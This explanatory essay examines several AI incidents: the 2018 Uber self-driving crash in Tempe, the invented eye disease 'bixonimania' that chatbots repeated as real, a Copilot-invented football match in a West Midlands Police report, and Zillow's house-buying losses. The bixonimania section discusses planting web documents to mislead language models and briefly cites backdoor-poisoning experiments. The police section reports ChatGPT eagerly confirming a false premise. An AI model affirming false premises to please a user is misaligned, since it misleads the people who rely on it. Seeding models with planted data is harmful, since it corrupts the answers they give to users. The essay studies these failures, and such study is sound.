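| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
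| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors had detected her early enough, and her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing, but the system ignored her earlier positions each time it changed her label. It is less clear why the system never labelled her as a pedestrian. In one passage the NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, but in another it treats recognition and path prediction as separate weaknesses.

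People at Uber had the knowledge that the software lacked. The company's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and operators occasionally encountered people crossing outside crosswalks and were trained for it. The system's designers had chosen to leave out the missing goal, so more training data for the part that labels objects would not have supplied it.

The system recognised the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from her. Police estimated that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore have prevented the crash, and would at least have made the impact much slower.

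But Uber had limited the system's braking to 0.71 g and programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The system didn't alert the operator when the pause began. By the time it ended, braking within the limit could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. With 0.2 seconds left before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

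Volvo's emergency braking was off because its radar could interfere with Uber's and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but in a separate track test, the standard car also either avoided a dummy or slowed down a lot.

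### What the operator could see

The system gave the operator no useful warning. Its tablet showed the route and the car's movement, and its alert came too late. But she could have seen the woman through the windscreen. Investigators who visited the road at the same hour found the street lighting sufficient, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

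While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records showed that the phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. If a system's failures come at random moments, an operator who looks away 34% of the time will be looking away when about a third of them begin.

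Uber could have known about this. A camera recorded the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the video. This operator had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand and had earned a performance reward in late 2017. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two operators to one, which left the remaining operator with more to do and no second observer.

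The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency; the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB does not assign blame, so these findings do not mean that the operator was most to blame. It also concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. On that evidence, Uber should have expected its operators to look away at times, and its design left nothing else to stop the car when they did.

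Uber changed much of this before it resumed testing in December 2018. The system now kept an object's earlier positions after its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, and could brake to reduce the force of a crash it couldn't prevent. Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second operator back in the car. A new camera system raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. The changes to tracking and braking could have helped even if the system still mistook a person with a bicycle for something else.

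### An invented eye disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show her students how text from the web ends up in language models' answers. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, in early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed) about bixonimania, an invented eye condition linked to screen use. That April, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini said that blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit.

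Some of these answers came from asking about bixonimania directly, which assumes that it exists. Questions about symptoms are a better test, and the chatbots did less badly on those. In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the chatbots first suggested real conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

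Anyone who opened the preprints could have seen that they were not serious. One stated that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. A patient reading a chatbot's summary would not have seen these signs.

Researchers cited the invented disease too. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that a paper in a peer-reviewed journal had described bixonimania as an emerging condition. In March 2026 the journal *Cureus* retracted a paper by three dermatologists in India on dark skin around the eyes. The notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), lists three irrelevant references in the paper, one of them to "a fictitious disease". It doesn't name the disease, but the paper's subject matches Osmanovic Thunström's description. The dermatologists disagreed with the retraction.

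Given that reference, it's likely that nobody, including the reviewers, had read the source properly. Osmanovic Thunström links such mistakes to researchers' growing reliance on AI. That is plausible in general, but the notice doesn't show how this reference got into the paper, and people copied references without reading them long before chatbots existed.

### Training or web search

The published evidence on bixonimania doesn't establish whether the chatbots learned the term in training or found the pages through a web search while answering, though the case is often described as one of contaminated training data. Osmanovic Thunström planned the project around Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that developers use for training, but she also mentions that the models take in live information from the internet. Neither her interview nor the Smithsonian account describes a test to distinguish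 between the two explanations.

The timing makes web search the more likely explanation for at least some of the answers. The chatbots made their statements in April, at most a few months after the first posts, and developers usually need longer than that to collect text, train a model and release it. The number of documents also fits better with search. This team published four texts, and a search engine needs only one matching page, whereas 100 planted documents were too few to create a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. The comparison with those experiments is loose, because learning an unfamiliar word may take fewer examples than learning a trigger.

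The researchers could have helped to identify the source of the error by putting the same questions to the same model with web search on and off. If the model recognized the disease only with search on, the fault was a wrong input. If it recognized the disease either way, it had learned about it in training. They could also have compared models whose training data ended before and after the first post.

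The difference affects the remedy. The preprint server has since removed both papers, which could stop a chatbot from finding them there but wouldn't change a model already trained on them. The original experiment also can't be repeated cleanly, because news coverage and a Wikipedia page now describe the hoax. A current chatbot that correctly calls bixonimania fake may be relying on that coverage, so its answer is little evidence of how it would handle another invented disease.

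### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises the city council on events at sports grounds, decided that fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match at Aston Villa. It relied mainly on West Midlands Police. In a later report to the group, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place.

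The error came from Microsoft Copilot. Someone from the force said so in an interview with Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, and called it "an AI hallucination". Cooke reported this to the home secretary as part of his preliminary views in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026). The chief constable had already confirmed that the error came from Copilot in a letter to MPs, which the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) describes.

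The order of events shows what the invented match could and could not have caused:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | Police brief the group, without material inaccuracies in the main presentation |
| 10 October | A senior officer sends the group's chair a letter with false claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam |
| 16 October | The group decides to exclude the fans |
| 24 October | The group meets again and receives the written report with the invented match |
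| 1 December | The chief constable tells MPs that the match came from "social media scraping", not AI |
| 6 January 2026 | He tells them that the force does not use AI and that the match came from a Google search |
| 12 January | He writes to correct this |

The invented match can't have caused the decision of 16 October, because it first appeared in a document eight days later. It could have helped keep the ban in place, since the group's chair called the meeting on 24 October "a wholly fresh consideration". The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC) describes the later document as having "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", which fits only the second decision.

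Other AI output may have mattered more than the match that never happened. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of the claims about Amsterdam in the letter of 10 October came from an AI search, and the police's view of events there was the "tipping point" for the ban. These claims received less attention, perhaps because a nonexistent match is easier to explain.

It is hard to tell how much of the false information came from a machine. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the written report and traced only one, the match, to Copilot. The report also put the number of police officers on duty in Amsterdam at 5,000, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption". The force's own records gave the number as 2,000, and Dutch commanders told inspectors it was 1,200. The report also stated that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police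 described one Maccabi fan whom other people had thrown into a canal.

### Why nobody caught the error

Anyone could have found the mistake quickly by checking a list of West Ham's results. The force had a unit for checking intelligence, but Cooke found that some of the material in the report had not gone through it, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. He concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment, with officers giving too much weight to information that fitted what they already believed about the fans. The safety group did not firmly challenge the police.

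Automation bias is a poor explanation for the senior officers' part in this. The Home Affairs Committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that nobody initially told the two most senior officers involved about it. They and the safety group were reading what looked like ordinary police work. A warning to be careful with AI would not have helped someone who did not know AI had supplied the claim. In the experiments on over-reliance, by contrast, people usually know which advice comes from a model.

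The person who ran the search could have checked the result. In August 2026, the IOPC announced that it was investigating a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The investigation was still under way, but if the allegations are true, the force missed its best chance to stop the error, which came at the first step, before a senior officer approved a document containing it.

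The cause of the false output is less certain. After the error became public, LBC, a British radio station, asked ChatGPT whether the match had been "one for the ages", and ChatGPT agreed enthusiastically. A leading question can thus produce this kind of error. But the police used Copilot, a different product, and LBC's question is not evidence of what they typed.

### Zillow's losses on houses

In other cases, outsiders can't tell whether the model or the management was at fault. Zillow, a US property website, bought and resold houses, using software to estimate what they would sell for. In November 2021 it announced that it would close this business, and it wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. The company blamed the difficulty of forecasting prices, but according to press accounts, managers had raised offers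 so that the company could buy more houses.

Both explanations are plausible. House prices had risen unusually fast during the pandemic, and a model trained on those months would predict prices that were too high when growth slowed. Deliberately raising offers would also make the company overpay, even if every forecast was right.

The two causes can also add to each other, because owners choose whether to accept. Suppose a model's estimates are right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 5% of a house's value. If owners know exactly what their houses are worth and accept only higher offers, the company buys half the houses and overpays by 4% on average. If managers add 3% to every offer, the company buys 73% of the houses and overpays by 5.3% on average. The total loss nearly doubles, even though the model is the same.

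An investigator could separate the two causes by comparing the model's original estimates with later sale prices, including those of houses the company failed to buy. If the estimates were too high across all the houses, the model was at fault. If they were right on average but the offers were well above them, the main cause was management's choice. Managers would also share some responsibility for a bad model if they had seen the market turn and kept buying at the same pace.

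### What incident records can show

An investigation can establish the order of events and often the mechanism, but only as far as the records allow. The Uber car recorded the labels it assigned and its speed several times a second, so the NTSB could check people's statements against data. The operator said she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed that she had not. The West Midlands inspectors could not establish exactly what Dutch police had said in a crucial call, because they had no recording and the officer who took notes by hand had thrown them away.

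Investigators can also test what would have prevented a failure, as Volvo did with simulations. But a single accident can't show how often such failures happen. One death in about 50,000 drives round the Tempe route would be statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one death in 9,000 drives to one in 2 million. Even that range is misleading, because the only reason to single out this route is that someone died there. Uber was also testing on four other routes in the area and in other cities.

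Even a large collection of incidents doesn't show how often systems fail. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, relies heavily on press reports, and reporters don't record how often a system worked. More entries could mean that systems are failing more often, that more people are using them, or that journalists have become more interested in them.

Companies' own records are more complete. Besides the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. A reader who knew only about Tempe would have a very different picture of what typically went wrong. But these records are incomplete too, because they omit near misses.

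Incident reports are especially poor evidence of how well people catch a model's errors. Suppose models in two hospitals each give 1,000 wrong answers, and staff accept 600 at the first hospital and 50 at the second. If only accepted errors cause harm, and only harm leads to a report, every report from either hospital will involve an error that staff missed. Judging by the reports alone, staff at both hospitals would seem to accept 100% of wrong answers, when the actual shares are 60% and 5%.

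Some faults produce no incident, such as the racial bias in the cost-based model that Obermeyer and colleagues audited. Incident databases will therefore contain many crashes and absurd statements but few of the errors that are spread thinly across a population, even if those errors do more damage.

Publicity also affects which failures people investigate. The false claims in Birmingham came to light after an unusual decision that drew national attention, followed by a newspaper article, parliamentary hearings and an inspection. An invented detail in a routine police report is unlikely to get that scrutiny. Bixonimania became known because its inventor was watching for it. Neither case shows how many similar errors remain undiscovered.

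Knowing the outcome also makes a failure look more obvious than it was. A reader of the Tempe timeline knows from the start that the object is a woman about to cross, so each wrong label looks like a missed chance. Uber's engineers had to weigh that danger against many others, including false alarms that could make a car brake suddenly in traffic. The company's supervision of its operators is harder to excuse on these grounds. On the previous lap, about 23 minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Nobody reported it because nothing happened. If supervisors had regularly watched a random sample of ordinary trips, they could have measured how often operators looked away before the crash occurred.
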